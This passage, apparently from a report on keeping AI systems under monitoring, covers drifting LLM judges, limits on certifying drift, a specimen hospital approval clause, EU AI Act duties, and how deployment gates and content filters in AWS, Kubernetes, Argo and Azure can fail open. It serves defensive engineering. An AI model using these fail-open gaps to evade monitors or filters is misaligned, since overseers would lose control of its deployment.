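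An outside company owns this AI judge, and Nesen and colleagues warn that it could change the judge between runs without notice, though they do not report that this has happened. To indicate how much a change could matter, they point to what happened when they changed the judge's prompt themselves. They altered the scoring instructions and the response format, but not the task descriptions.

| Judge | AUC with the original prompt | AUC with the new prompt |
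|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |

The new prompt was tuned for o3, and it lowered GPT-5's performance to little better than chance. Even with o3, the share of bad recommendations caught on the benchmark fell from 75% to 58%. Target still uses the prompt with o3 because it produces fewer alerts and fewer badly formatted answers.

To detect changes in the judge, MOSS compares the judge's average score and alert rate with those of the past seven days. It sends a warning if the average drops by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points. It also compares the past seven days with the past 30, and sends a warning if the average has fallen by one point or the alert rate has risen by 10 percentage points.

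These thresholds may be too loose. The prompt change made the o3 judge miss many more bad recommendations, but the alert-rate check would not have detected it, because the check looks for rises and o3's alert rate on the benchmark fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. Slow drift can also go undetected, because the 30-day reference window moves along with it. The midpoints of the 7-day and 30-day windows are only 11.5 days apart. If the average score fell steadily by 2.5 points each month and the alert rate rose by 25 percentage points each month, both differences would stay just below the limits. Nesen and colleagues call the thresholds heuristics and have not yet measured their false-alert rates or delays. An error in the drift check also never stops a run, so this second layer of monitoring fails open.

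Even a correct warning doesn't distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the recommendations. Nesen and colleagues therefore intend the check to be used alongside a fixed set of examples that the judge rescores periodically. If those scores change, the judge has changed. The hospital could do the same with 200 old X-rays whose correct ranking it knows. Any monitor that is a model should have such a set.

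Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that an agent monitoring another agent has the same reliability limits as the one it supervises. This could create a regress, since the monitor would need a monitor too. They add that rules written by people can offer formal guarantees but may not cover new kinds of failure. They see designing monitors that fail independently of the agent as a key challenge, but they list it as a topic for research and did not test it.

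The experiments make the concern reasonable. They covered 15 models on two sets of tasks, with five runs per task. Even with the setting that minimises randomness, where a model offered one, agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next. Many were also sensitive to rewording of the instructions. A monitor with the same weaknesses might flag an action once and approve the identical action later. But the agents were booking flights and searching the web. Judging a finished action may be easier than carrying one out, so the results don't show how consistent a monitor would be.

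A monitor doesn't always need another monitor to check it. The check with 200 old X-rays needs only a program that compares two lists of numbers, and a person can verify that program. But a model and its monitor can still fail from a common cause. If both come from one supplier, a single update can change both on the same night. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also works only while that reasoning stays readable.

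### What no monitor can certify

Better tests and independent monitors still leave one gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a monitor that reads only a system's own record can't always certify that the system hasn't drifted. They define drift as a departure from the goal people set for the system. The record contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, outputs, internal states and logs.

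The argument relies on two assumptions and a strict definition:

- Two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but one has drifted and the other hasn't.
- The monitor's answer depends only on the record and on fixed settings.
- To certify the absence of drift, the monitor must answer "no drift" in every run without drift and in no other run.

The two runs have the same record, so the monitor gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Adding monitors doesn't help if they read the same record. Li and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must update one service but can reach it only through an alias. If the alias points to another service but the agent receives the same messages as before, the record doesn't show the mistake.

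The hospital's new infection, with its faint haze, is similar because the same images and scores could come from a day when the model was right or a day when it was dangerously wrong.

The proof is valid, so the argument depends on its assumptions, mainly the one about two identical records. Li and colleagues accept that people must establish this assumption for each deployment. It fails where the record is enough to answer the question, as when a program checks a mathematical proof line by line. It can also stop holding when someone adds information. For example, if the coding agent receives the authenticated identity of the service behind the alias, the two runs no longer look the same.

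The definition of certification is also much stricter than any gate needs. A monitor that made one mistake in a million runs would fail it, but the hospital's gate requires only a low enough probability of harm. The proposition doesn't establish how common the ambiguous cases are, and Li and colleagues agree that a monitor can still offer useful statistical guarantees.

For the hospital, the result is most useful as a limit on the monitors' power to detect harmful drift. Suppose one harmful drift in five leaves the images and scores unchanged. Three independent monitors that each detect 80% of the visible drift would together detect 99% of it, but only 79% of all harmful drift. Even a hundred such monitors could not detect more than 80%. Because they all rely on the same record of images and scores, they share a common cause of failure, and only a source of information outside that record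 can raise the limit.

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such information enters, and in their subtitle they call human judgment "a structural requirement". Their proposition doesn't show that human judgment is required, because the missing information could come from a laboratory test or a database, with no person involved in the check. They argue for human judgment from a separate premise, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and change a system's goals. Many readers will accept this premise, but the proof doesn't establish it.

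Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that simulates another program and switches goals if that program ever stops. Deciding whether the system keeps its goal would require deciding whether the other program stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. This matters little to a gate that decides every hour about one particular model, and Li and colleagues note that simulation can check any fixed period in the systems they describe.

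The reliability of each step can guide how often an agent should bring in outside information during a long task. If each step has a probability of at least p of being correct, given that the earlier steps were correct, then the probability that L steps are all correct is at least p to the power L. With p = 0.95, a check every 13 steps keeps this probability above 50%, while a target of 90% requires a check every two steps. Using the formula requires measuring p in the actual deployment. An agent that sends email also needs a check before sending any message it can't take back.

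The hospital already has outside information, because radiologists read every image. Suppose 240 of a day's X-rays show emergencies, and the model normally ranks 5% of them low, or 12 a day. If the new infection raised this to 10%, the count would rise to 24, an increase of more than three times the usual daily variation. The hospital would probably notice within a day or two, provided its radiologists recognise the infection and someone compares their readings with the model's rankings.

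## How to write monitor failure into a deployment approval

These limits are binding only once the hospital writes them into the model's deployment approval. If an approval requires only that a drift monitor be in place before release, it remains valid even if somebody switches the monitor off the next day. A continuing condition, such as "the model may run only while a working monitor checks it", has to stay true after release for the approval to remain valid.

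That sentence is too strict by itself, because even a good monitor is sometimes down, and the hospital would then have to stop the model or run it without approval. Staff who keep having to break a rule will probably stop taking it seriously. The approval should assume that the monitor will sometimes fail and say what happens when it does.

A condition that the hospital met before release can also lapse even though nothing has failed. Suppose the acceptance test covered ten scanners and the hospital buys an eleventh. The test result is still correct, but it no longer covers all the images the model receives. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, list such changes for robots, including new sensors, software updates and new users. They recommend working out which claims and tests a change affects, so that most changes don't require a complete new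 approval.

### The parts of a clause

Yang and colleagues survey research on AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. They want five things written down for every condition a monitor checks. The table's middle column applies their list to drift in the hospital's model, and the last column applies it to the monitor itself.

| What to specify | Drift | Monitor failure |
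|---|---|---|
| The assumption | Live images and scores resemble the reference. | The monitor would report drift if it occurred. |
| The signal and how often it arrives | An hourly comparison of the latest 200 images | An hourly heartbeat with the model version, reference and image count |
| The rule for deciding that the assumption no longer holds | The difference exceeds the alarm threshold. | Two reports in a row are missing, or a report has the wrong details. |
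| The response and its deadline | A radiologist examines the images within two hours. | The gate holds new releases at once, and a radiologist starts to skim low-ranked images within 24 hours. |
| The person who confirms or resolves it | The radiologist in charge | The engineer on call |

The last column is an addition. Yang and colleagues write that monitors can fail through incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts, and that developers must specify what happens then. They require a robot's local safety protection to stay available when central monitoring or remote services are unavailable, but leave each developer to define the rest of the response. A simple way to define it is to treat "the monitor works" as one more assumption to check, because the hospital must then name a signal, a deadline and a person for monitor failure, as it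 does for the other assumptions.

The list comes from a review of other research, which did not test it. It is also incomplete for a gate that makes several kinds of decision, because a single response can't fit both a new release and a running model, and the list leaves out waivers. A complete monitor-failure clause needs eight parts.

| Part | What the clause states | What may happen without it |
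|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Which monitor, reference, model versions and scanners it covers | A monitor attached to the old version satisfies the approval. |
| Failure | Which statuses and test results count, and when the outage began | Staff debate whether silence is a failure while the model keeps running. |
| Response | What the gate does at each decision point | The gate stops a running model under a rule meant for releases. |
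| Time limit | When each further step follows | A temporary arrangement becomes permanent. |
| Compensating measures | Who checks what, and how often | The approval requires "human review", but nobody is on the rota to do it. |
| Waivers | Who may depart from the rule, and for how long | Staff bypass the gate informally. |
| Notice | Who receives a message, and what it contains | The radiologists don't know that nobody is checking the ranking. |
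| Return to normal | Which tests the monitor has to pass, and who accepts them | One normal report ends the outage. |

The part on the monitor should also list what the monitor can't detect. In the hospital's case, this includes the new infection with its faint haze. The clause can then require the check that covers it, a daily count of emergencies the model ranked low. That check should continue whether or not the monitor works.

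Yang and colleagues allow four responses before a robot carries out a task: allow it, restrict it, deny it or pass it to a person. The decision depends partly on whether monitoring and a fallback are available. Stopping isn't always safe, since the robot may be physically supporting a patient. If it continues in a restricted mode, they want that mode to have its own explicit limits. For a model that ranks X-rays, such a limit could be written as "No X-ray waits more than an hour longer than it would in order of arrival." "Use the ranking with caution" would be too vague, because no one could tell whether a radiologist had complied.

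They also propose six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 for a system with no supported claim to T5 for one whose operators keep its evidence valid through changes. A robot can lose its level if its monitoring becomes unavailable. This is a useful alternative to withdrawing an approval, because a system that has lost some of its evidence may still have enough for a narrower use. But they don't say how many levels a robot should drop, and they describe the scale as a tool for analysis, not for certification. An organisation using it would still have to define the narrower use in advance.

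The approval should specify what the failure notice will say as well as who will receive it. Yang and colleagues point out that a takeover button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. When a robot hands control to a person, they want the message to include the current state, the hazard, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. The hospital's message could read: "There has been no drift check since 21:00. The model is still ranking images. Start skimming low-ranked images by 21:00 tomorrow. To stop the ranking, call the engineer on call." At a change of shift, the next radiologist should confirm that she has taken over the task, because otherwise each may assume the other is doing it.

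Yang and colleagues require that the problem be resolved and the authority to run be renewed before normal operation resumes. They also want a limit on automatic recovery attempts. A monitor that restarts itself every ten minutes might send heartbeats often enough to satisfy the gate without ever completing a comparison.

### Waivers

A waiver lets the hospital depart from the clause for a limited time. The hospital needs this option because following the clause will sometimes be a mistake, for example when the monitor fails on the day the hospital wants to release a version that fixes a dangerous fault.

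The person who grants a waiver must be reachable at night and shouldn't have a project that depends on the waiver. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the people working at night are rarely the most senior. The EU's AI Act resolves a similar problem for the police. Under Article 26, a police force that uses AI to search recorded images for a particular suspect generally needs authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which it may request beforehand or up to 48 hours later. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

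The hospital can copy this arrangement. The radiologist in charge grants a waiver at night, and the medical director confirms or ends it within 48 hours. If the director does nothing, the waiver should lapse, so that the hospital returns to its normal rule even if the director overlooks the message.

The expected harm rises each time a waiver is renewed, because the chance that drift has already started keeps growing. Even with a daily review that prevents 80% of the harm, the expected harm from an unmonitored week is about 1 in the first week, 2.9 in the second, 4.9 in the third and 6.9 in the fourth. The fourth week's expected harm is still less than the loss of 70 from stopping the model for a week, but only if the original estimates are right. A renewal should require new evidence, such as what the review has found so far, and a second person's agreement.

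The clause should not let anyone switch off the logs or waive the review of low-ranked images. The hospital needs the logs to examine the unobserved period later, and the case for letting the model run depends on the review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or put their name on them, and "deployers", who use them. A hospital that builds its own model is probably both. The rules below apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

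Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, they must suspend its use. They must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the public body that supervises such products.

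The article doesn't say what a deployer must do when monitoring stops. It requires a deployer to suspend the system if there is reason to suspect a risk, but a broken monitor gives it no such reason. Saltzer and Schroeder found the same weakness in rules of exclusion, which let everything through unless somebody objects. A deployer that leaves its monitor broken for months is hardly monitoring the system, so the loophole isn't complete. But the article gives no number of hours or days after which a gap becomes a breach.

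Under the same article, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU database in which it should be registered. A deployer that fails to monitor a system may face a fine, but it isn't automatically barred from using the system.

Whether a silent monitor counts as a "reason to consider" that there is a risk probably depends on why it is silent. An expired login is no reason to doubt the model. But if a new image format may have broken both the monitor and the model, a supervisor could reasonably expect the hospital to suspend the model, even though flagging comes out better on the hospital's own figures in this case. The article doesn't mention weighing one loss against the other, so the hospital may have to stop the model anyway. It should take legal advice on this before finalising the clause. It is also unclear whether returning to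 the old version would count as suspending "that system".

A provider can remove much of the uncertainty by stating in the instructions how long the model may run without a working monitor. Deployers have to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so a limit of seven days, for example, would bind every hospital that uses the model. The deployer also has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiologist who has to review low-ranked images but isn't allowed to stop the ranking would lack the necessary authority.

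The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a plan that forms part of its technical documentation. They can scale the monitoring to the risk, and the data may come from deployers. The article doesn't specify what should happen to the system if monitoring stops. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Adding a line to that template for what happens if monitoring stops would help hospitals more than most refinements in this field, because every provider would have to fill it in.

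The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. It doesn't explicitly require a log of the monitor's own status, so the hospital's clause should. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is long enough to count the unmonitored days in any 90-day period, but if a fault went unnoticed for a year, logs kept for only six months would no longer show when it began.

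The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system and its surroundings. It adds that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, which reproduces the Act's explanation, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely stop operating when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. The engineering sense of "fail-safe" is broader, since the least harmful response may be to keep running, so a hospital that uses the term in an approval should define it.

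| Provision | Does it require monitoring? | What follows if monitoring stops? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | No, but the system must be able to log what monitoring needs. | It doesn't say. | Provider |
| Article 15 | No | It doesn't say, and backup plans are optional. | Provider |
| Article 26 | Yes, following the instructions for use | It doesn't say, but use must stop if there is reason to suspect a risk. | Deployer |
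| Article 72 | Yes, throughout the system's lifetime | It doesn't say. | Provider |

Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers by following those rules. Their supervisors' expectations therefore matter more to them than the Act's wording.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. As amended in July by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies Articles 12, 15 and 26 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The later date will probably apply to a model that ranks X-rays, as a medical device.

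Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the new dates don't cover. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 72 requires providers to check their systems against requirements that don't apply until the later dates, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

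Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A model that a private hospital puts into service in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The hospital should find out whether retraining the model after drift would count as a significant change, because retraining might then bring all the duties into force. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could settle when a deployer must suspend a system because its monitor is broken.

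### Approvals that expire

Since the Act doesn't say what should happen to a model when its monitoring stops, some writers want the approval to lapse. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate that acts as a licence for one AI system in one setting. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could query it by computer. It would contain the system's permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a code that identifies the evidence behind the decision. The code changes if anyone alters the evidence, so later edits would be detectable.

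Before an assessment starts, the software would check whether all the required evidence is present. If something is missing, the system gets a denial or goes to a person for review, depending on the policy. The assessment then scores the system from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with its intended purpose (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). The system passes if

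min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold for that country and field. Taking the minimum means that a high score in one area can't make up for a low one in another. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to exceed the threshold.

The formula is backwards. Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm and E as the size of the effects on others, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. Elsewhere he describes drift pushing a risk score below its threshold, so he presumably means a scale on which higher is safer. The formula also has only two results, "approved" and "denied", although the text adds a third, "approved with conditions", which is the one a hospital with a broken monitor needs most.

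After approval, the certificate can be suspended or revoked if there is a serious incident, the evidence proves inaccurate or incomplete, the system changes beyond its approved scope or the regulator raises the thresholds. Saparning calls authorisation "a continuing state, not a one-time approval", so a system that drifts out of compliance would automatically lose its licence. He argues that current rules offer no way to enforce monitoring when a system gets worse, but he overlooks the deployer's duty under the AI Act to suspend such a system. As he describes it, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, helps organisations identify and measure risks but sets no thresholds or decision rules. Each organisation therefore has to decide for itself what a broken monitor means for deployment.

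Saparning's proposal doesn't specify how a broken monitor would affect the scores. One option is to widen the confidence intervals for each day without monitoring. Suppose the model's risk score is 85, give or take 5, and the threshold is 75. If the interval widened by one point on either side each day, its lower end would fall from 80 to 75 by the fifth day. On the sixth it would drop below the threshold, and the approval would lapse without anyone having to revoke it. The rate of one point a day is invented, and setting a real one would require the same evidence about drift as setting the hospital's time limit.

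An expiry date has an advantage over revocation when a monitor fails silently, because revocation requires somebody to notice the problem and act. If an approval lapses by itself and renewal requires proof that the monitor works, the failure will come to light at renewal. The approval will also lapse if everybody has forgotten about the model.

One objection is that an approval can lapse when nothing is wrong with the model. The person who signs renewals may be on holiday, a form may have the wrong version number, or the server that issues certificates may be down. Saparning treats some of this as a merit, citing mechanically sound aircraft that are grounded because of faulty documents. But aviation can be strict about records partly because its minimum equipment lists already specify which defects can wait for repair.

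By the hospital's figures, the expected loss depends heavily on what happens when the approval expires. Suppose it lapses through an oversight on a Friday evening and nobody can renew it until Monday evening. Stopping the model for those three days loses 30, while letting it rank images and having a radiologist skim the low-ranked ones has an expected loss of about 1.6. Even if the lapse came from a real problem and the chance of a fault were 10%, the second option's expected loss would be 13.5. Stopping the model has the lower expected loss only if nearly one lapsed approval in four belongs to a faulty model, which seems very unlikely if most lapses are clerical.

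The objection is therefore strong against automatic shutdown but weak against expiry dates. When an approval expires, the hospital should hold new versions at once, because delaying them does little harm, and review the running model during a short grace period. It should stop the model only if nobody renews the approval before that period ends. The hospital can also reduce accidental lapses by sending reminders a month ahead and giving its eight models different expiry dates, so that one missed week doesn't affect them all.

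Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation. Giving more parties the power to stop a dangerous system also raises the chance that one of them will stop a sound one by mistake, and he doesn't describe an appeal or a grace period. He hasn't tested the proposal, and he predicts that whoever runs the certification would gain lock-in and "economic rents". That would give them a reason to make certificates indispensable, whether or not they prevent much harm. A hospital can get most of the benefit by putting an expiry date in its own approval.

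Such an approval could reasonably last twelve months, because the estimates behind it need revision. After a year without harmful drift, the hospital can rule out rates above about 0.008 a day with 95% confidence, and after three years, rates above about 0.003. If it has been using the cautious figure, it could then extend the limit on time without review from about 1.6 days to 2.7. The renewal is also a good time to check whether the hospital still has enough radiologists to work without the model.

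### A specimen clause

The hospital's approval could contain the following text. The times assume that the estimates used so far are correct, and another organisation would need its own.

1. Every hour, the drift monitor compares the latest 200 X-rays and their urgency scores with the approved reference set. It covers every version in use and all ten scanners. It can't detect a change in disease that leaves images and scores unchanged, so a radiologist also counts each day's emergencies that the model ranked low.
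2. The monitor has failed if two hourly reports in a row are missing, if the newest image in a report is more than two hours old, or if a report has the wrong version or reference. It has also failed if it misses drift in altered test images, if nobody acknowledges a test alert, or if staff find any other reason why it would not report drift. In full service, a report on fewer than 200 images counts as a failure too. The outage begins at the time of the newest image behind the last valid result.
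3. During an outage, no new version goes live. A version in a staged rollout keeps its current share of X-rays, but the time doesn't count towards the next stage. The version in full service continues under item 4. At all times, X-rays of a kind missing from the acceptance test go to a radiologist without a rank.
4. Within 24 hours, a radiologist starts to skim all low-ranked X-rays every day. From day three, no X-ray may wait more than an hour longer than it would in order of arrival. On day seven, the hospital returns to the old version if the monitor works for it. If not, the medical director stops the model or grants an extension. On day 30, radiologists return to reading in order of arrival.
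5. If the cause is unknown or may also have affected the model, the hospital completes the steps for the first seven days within 12 hours. If there are signs that someone has tampered with the model, radiologists stop using its ranking at once.
6. The radiologist in charge may waive item 3 or 4 for up to 48 hours. The waiver then lapses unless the medical director confirms it. The director may extend a waiver or an outage by up to seven days at a time, and from the second extension the chief executive has to agree. Nobody who works on the model may grant a waiver. Each one states the reason, the missing evidence and the end time. No waiver may cancel the skimming, the logs, item 5 or the limit of 30 days.
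7. The gate immediately alerts the engineer on call and the radiologist in charge. If there is reason to think that the model may endanger patients, the hospital suspends it and informs the supplier and the authority without undue delay.
8. The outage ends when the monitor has passed its tests on altered and unaltered images, returned five normal results on separate batches and checked the stored images from the outage. A new failure before then continues the same outage. If the check finds drift, the medical director has to approve the return to normal service. The director also decides whether the model may stay in use if it has run unmonitored for more than seven days in any 90.
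9. The approval expires after 12 months. New versions are then on hold. The running model may continue for 14 days with daily skimming, and then stops unless the medical director has renewed the approval.

Suppose the monitor's login expires just after its 9 p.m. report on a Friday, while a new version is ranking 5% of the X-rays. At 11 p.m. the gate records the monitor as "unreachable" and alerts the engineer and the radiologist. By 1 a.m. the engineer has found the expired login and concluded that nothing else uses it, so the ordinary schedule applies. The new version stays at 5%, and a radiologist starts skimming on Saturday evening. The only person who can renew the login returns at noon on Sunday. The monitor then passes its tests and needs ten hours for five batches, so the outage ends at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, 49 hours after it began.

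The schedule depends on what the engineer concluded about the cause at one in the morning. If the model also got some of its data through the same login, the chance of a fault might be 10%. The expected harm over the weekend would then be about 24, or 12 times the budget for one outage. A second engineer should therefore check the cause on Saturday morning, while there is still time to move the skimming earlier.

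## How to configure and test the gate

On that Friday night, the gate holds the new version at 5% only if its settings match the hospital's approval. Many settings in release software are still the supplier's defaults, so the software can let the release continue when the approval requires a hold.

Suppose the hospital builds its gate from two Amazon tools. CloudWatch collects measurements and raises alarms. CodeDeploy installs new versions of software and can stop partway if an alarm goes off. Every hour the drift monitor sends CloudWatch the distance between the latest images and the reference. A distance above 0.12 is too large.

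### Four ways to treat missing data

A CloudWatch alarm has three states: OK, ALARM and INSUFFICIENT_DATA. According to AWS's *Alarm evaluation*, the last one means that the alarm has just started, the measurement is unavailable or there is too little data. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* lists four settings for a measurement that doesn't arrive:

- `missing`, the default, moves the alarm to INSUFFICIENT_DATA once all recent measurements are absent.
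- `ignore` leaves the alarm in its current state.
- `breaching` counts each absent measurement as a bad one.
- `notBreaching` counts each absent measurement as a good one.

AWS suggests treating missing data as `breaching` when an alarm triggers a rollback and watches a continuous measurement, because a gap in the data may mean that something is wrong. It recommends `notBreaching` for measurements that exist only when an error occurs. A drift monitor reports every hour whether or not it finds drift, so the hospital should choose `breaching` for releases.

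The missing-data settings take effect later than you might expect from their names. In one AWS example, an alarm requires three bad measurements, but CloudWatch retrieves the latest five in case some are missing.

| Latest five measurements, oldest first | `missing` | `ignore` | `breaching` | `notBreaching` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then four absent | OK | OK | OK | OK |
| All five absent | INSUFFICIENT_DATA | No change | ALARM | OK |
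| Two absent, one bad, two absent | ALARM | No change | ALARM | OK |

In the first row, the alarm stays OK under every setting because CloudWatch still counts the one good measurement. If CloudWatch also retrieved five of the hospital's hourly measurements, a monitor that stopped after its 9 p.m. report would leave the alarm at OK until 2 a.m., although the approval requires the gate to act at 11 p.m. The real delay could differ because the number of measurements CloudWatch retrieves depends on the alarm's settings. In the last row, the monitor detected drift just before it stopped reporting, but the alarm is OK under `notBreaching`.

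A hospital that uses one alarm for all ten scanners can also miss the loss of data from a single scanner. CloudWatch can run a query that returns a separate series of measurements for each scanner. If one series disappears, CloudWatch marks it as OK, whatever the setting for missing data. The setting applies to the alarm as a whole only if all ten series disappear.

### How two cautious defaults can fail open

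CodeDeploy's `ignorePollAlarmFailure` setting controls what happens when CodeDeploy can't retrieve an alarm's status. The default is false, which stops the deployment, according to AWS's *AlarmConfiguration*. CloudWatch also doesn't treat missing data as good, so the gate appears to fail closed.

Now suppose the monitor's login expires just after the 9 p.m. report, and both tools have their default settings:

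1. No new measurements reach CloudWatch, but the alarm stays OK until about 2 a.m.
2. The alarm then moves to INSUFFICIENT_DATA.
3. CodeDeploy requests the alarm's status and receives it, because CloudWatch itself is working. `ignorePollAlarmFailure` has no effect, since the request succeeded.
4. CodeDeploy finds no active alarm and continues the deployment.

The fourth step is an inference. AWS's documentation for CodeDeploy doesn't say outright what happens in the INSUFFICIENT_DATA state, but three of its pages support the inference. *Monitoring deployments with CloudWatch alarms in CodeDeploy* says that the deployment stops if an alarm is "activated". *Configure advanced options for a deployment group* describes the trigger as a measurement that crosses its threshold, which a missing measurement can't do. In *ErrorInformation*, the only error code that mentions alarms is `ALARM_ACTIVE`.

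AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* does cover missing data for another tool, AppConfig, which releases changes to a program's configuration. AppConfig rolls back a release if an alarm goes into "ALARM or INSUFFICIENT_DATA". If the monitor stopped sending data, the same alarm would therefore reverse a release in AppConfig but very probably let it continue in CodeDeploy. The hospital can check how CodeDeploy responds by stopping its monitor during a trial deployment.

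A new version widens the gap if the hospital creates a separate alarm for each version. Every CloudWatch alarm starts in INSUFFICIENT_DATA and stays there until its first evaluation, according to AWS's troubleshooting advice, so CodeDeploy could start a rollout before the new alarm has evaluated any measurements.

### Closing the gap

Setting missing data to `breaching` raises an alarm when the monitor stops sending data, and CodeDeploy acts on that alarm. In this example, though, the alarm comes three hours late. The hospital can remove the delay with a small program that every minute sends CloudWatch the age of the newest image behind the last valid result. The alarm goes off when that age reaches 120 minutes, which happens at 11 p.m. If the program stops, its measurements stop too, and the `breaching` setting raises the alarm after a few minutes.

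The hospital shouldn't connect this alarm to anything that shuts down the running model. AWS gives similar advice for its rented servers. Measurements sometimes go missing while a server is healthy, so for alarms that stop or restart a server, AWS recommends the `missing` setting, with action only in the ALARM state. AWS thus suggests different settings for reversing a release and for stopping something in use, and the hospital's costs support the same distinction.

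The `breaching` setting can also leave a deployment unprotected. ECS, Amazon's service for running packaged programs, ignores all alarms throughout a deployment if one of them is already in ALARM at the start, so that engineers can release a repair. If the monitor failed on Thursday, `breaching` would put the alarm in ALARM, and a version released through ECS on Friday would have no alarm protection. AWS's *How CloudWatch alarms detect Amazon ECS deployment failures* adds that ECS may miss an alarm if other services have used up the account's quota of status requests. A separate check should therefore confirm that the monitor works before any deployment begins.

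Some settings disable the gate. CodeDeploy has an "Ignore alarm configuration" option, which AWS describes as useful for temporarily switching alarms off. AppConfig doesn't roll back if somebody has disabled the alarm's actions. Either setting could stay in place after the emergency that justified it, so the hospital should treat both as waivers with an end time.

### Other deployment tools

Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, can call an outside program before it accepts a change. Its *Dynamic Admission Control* refers to this program as an admission webhook. A hospital could use one to refuse any model version that has no monitor. caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration* explains that if the webhook returns an unrecognised error, `Ignore` allows the request and `Fail` rejects it. That project uses `Ignore` by default, as did version 2.13 of KEDA, an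 add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* tells users to choose `Fail` if they always want the check. Anyone who installs an add-on should check whether it uses `Ignore` or `Fail`.

Argo Rollouts adds staged releases to Kubernetes. According to its *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a successful analysis lets the rollout continue, a failed one aborts it, and an inconclusive one pauses it until a person decides, which resembles a flag. How Argo classifies a missing result, such as NaN ("not a number"), depends on the conditions the engineer wrote. If the engineer wrote only a success condition, such as "at least 0.95", a NaN measurement makes the analysis fail. If the engineer also wrote "below 0.95" as a failure condition, NaN meets neither condition and the rollout pauses. The engineer can also list NaN as a success.

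The hospital's drift rule has the same sensitivity. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number returns false. If the distance is NaN, "hold if the distance is above 0.12" therefore releases the model, while "release only if the distance is at most 0.12" holds it. The first rule is based on what Saltzer and Schroeder call exclusion, and the second on what they call permission.

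Argo's documentation also has an example that would be dangerous for drift. When a monitoring service returns nothing because it has no data, the example replaces the empty result with zero and accepts any value below 0.05. This may be reasonable for an error rate, but a drift check configured this way would treat a missing result as zero drift and pass.

The gate can also pass a new version before the monitor has reported on it. In Argo's first example, the new version's share of traffic rises by 20 percentage points every ten minutes and reaches 100% after 40 minutes. If the analysis hasn't failed by then, the rollout counts as successful. The hospital's monitor reports once an hour, so its first report on the new version could come too late. Another option, `autoPromotionSeconds`, marks an unfinished analysis as successful when a timer runs out and then switches the traffic.

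According to AWS's overview of its deployment guardrails, SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, moves traffic to a new set of servers, watches alarms during a "baking period", and deletes the old servers if no alarm goes off. Automatic rollback doesn't work without alarms, according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*. Both sample alarms on that page set missing data to `notBreaching`. They track errors and response times, which may have no values when there is no traffic, but if an engineer copied one for a drift monitor, the alarm would show OK even when the monitor had stopped sending data. For some kinds of model, AWS skips the staged rollout and the final baking period and moves all traffic at once.

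### Filters on single requests

Request-level filters check one question or answer at a time. They aren't drift monitors, but engineers face the same choice when a filter fails.

Azure's content filter screens text going into and out of language models. According to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has HTTP code 200, which normally means success, and the only sign that filtering failed is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that checks only the code would treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object, and an application that must fail closed could withhold the answer whenever it finds one.

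LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, takes the opposite approach with several filters. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a filter that fails closed by default, so the user gets an error if LiteLLM can't reach it. Mend's *Error handling*, from an open-source guardrail library, describes a default it calls "fail-safe", which in practice fails open because the request may continue after a check crashes.

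| Tool | What counts as failure | Default response | Setting that changes it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | The webhook is unavailable or returns an unrecognised error | Varies by add-on; KEDA 2.13 allows the change | `failurePolicy` | A rejected request under `Fail`; the change goes ahead under `Ignore` |
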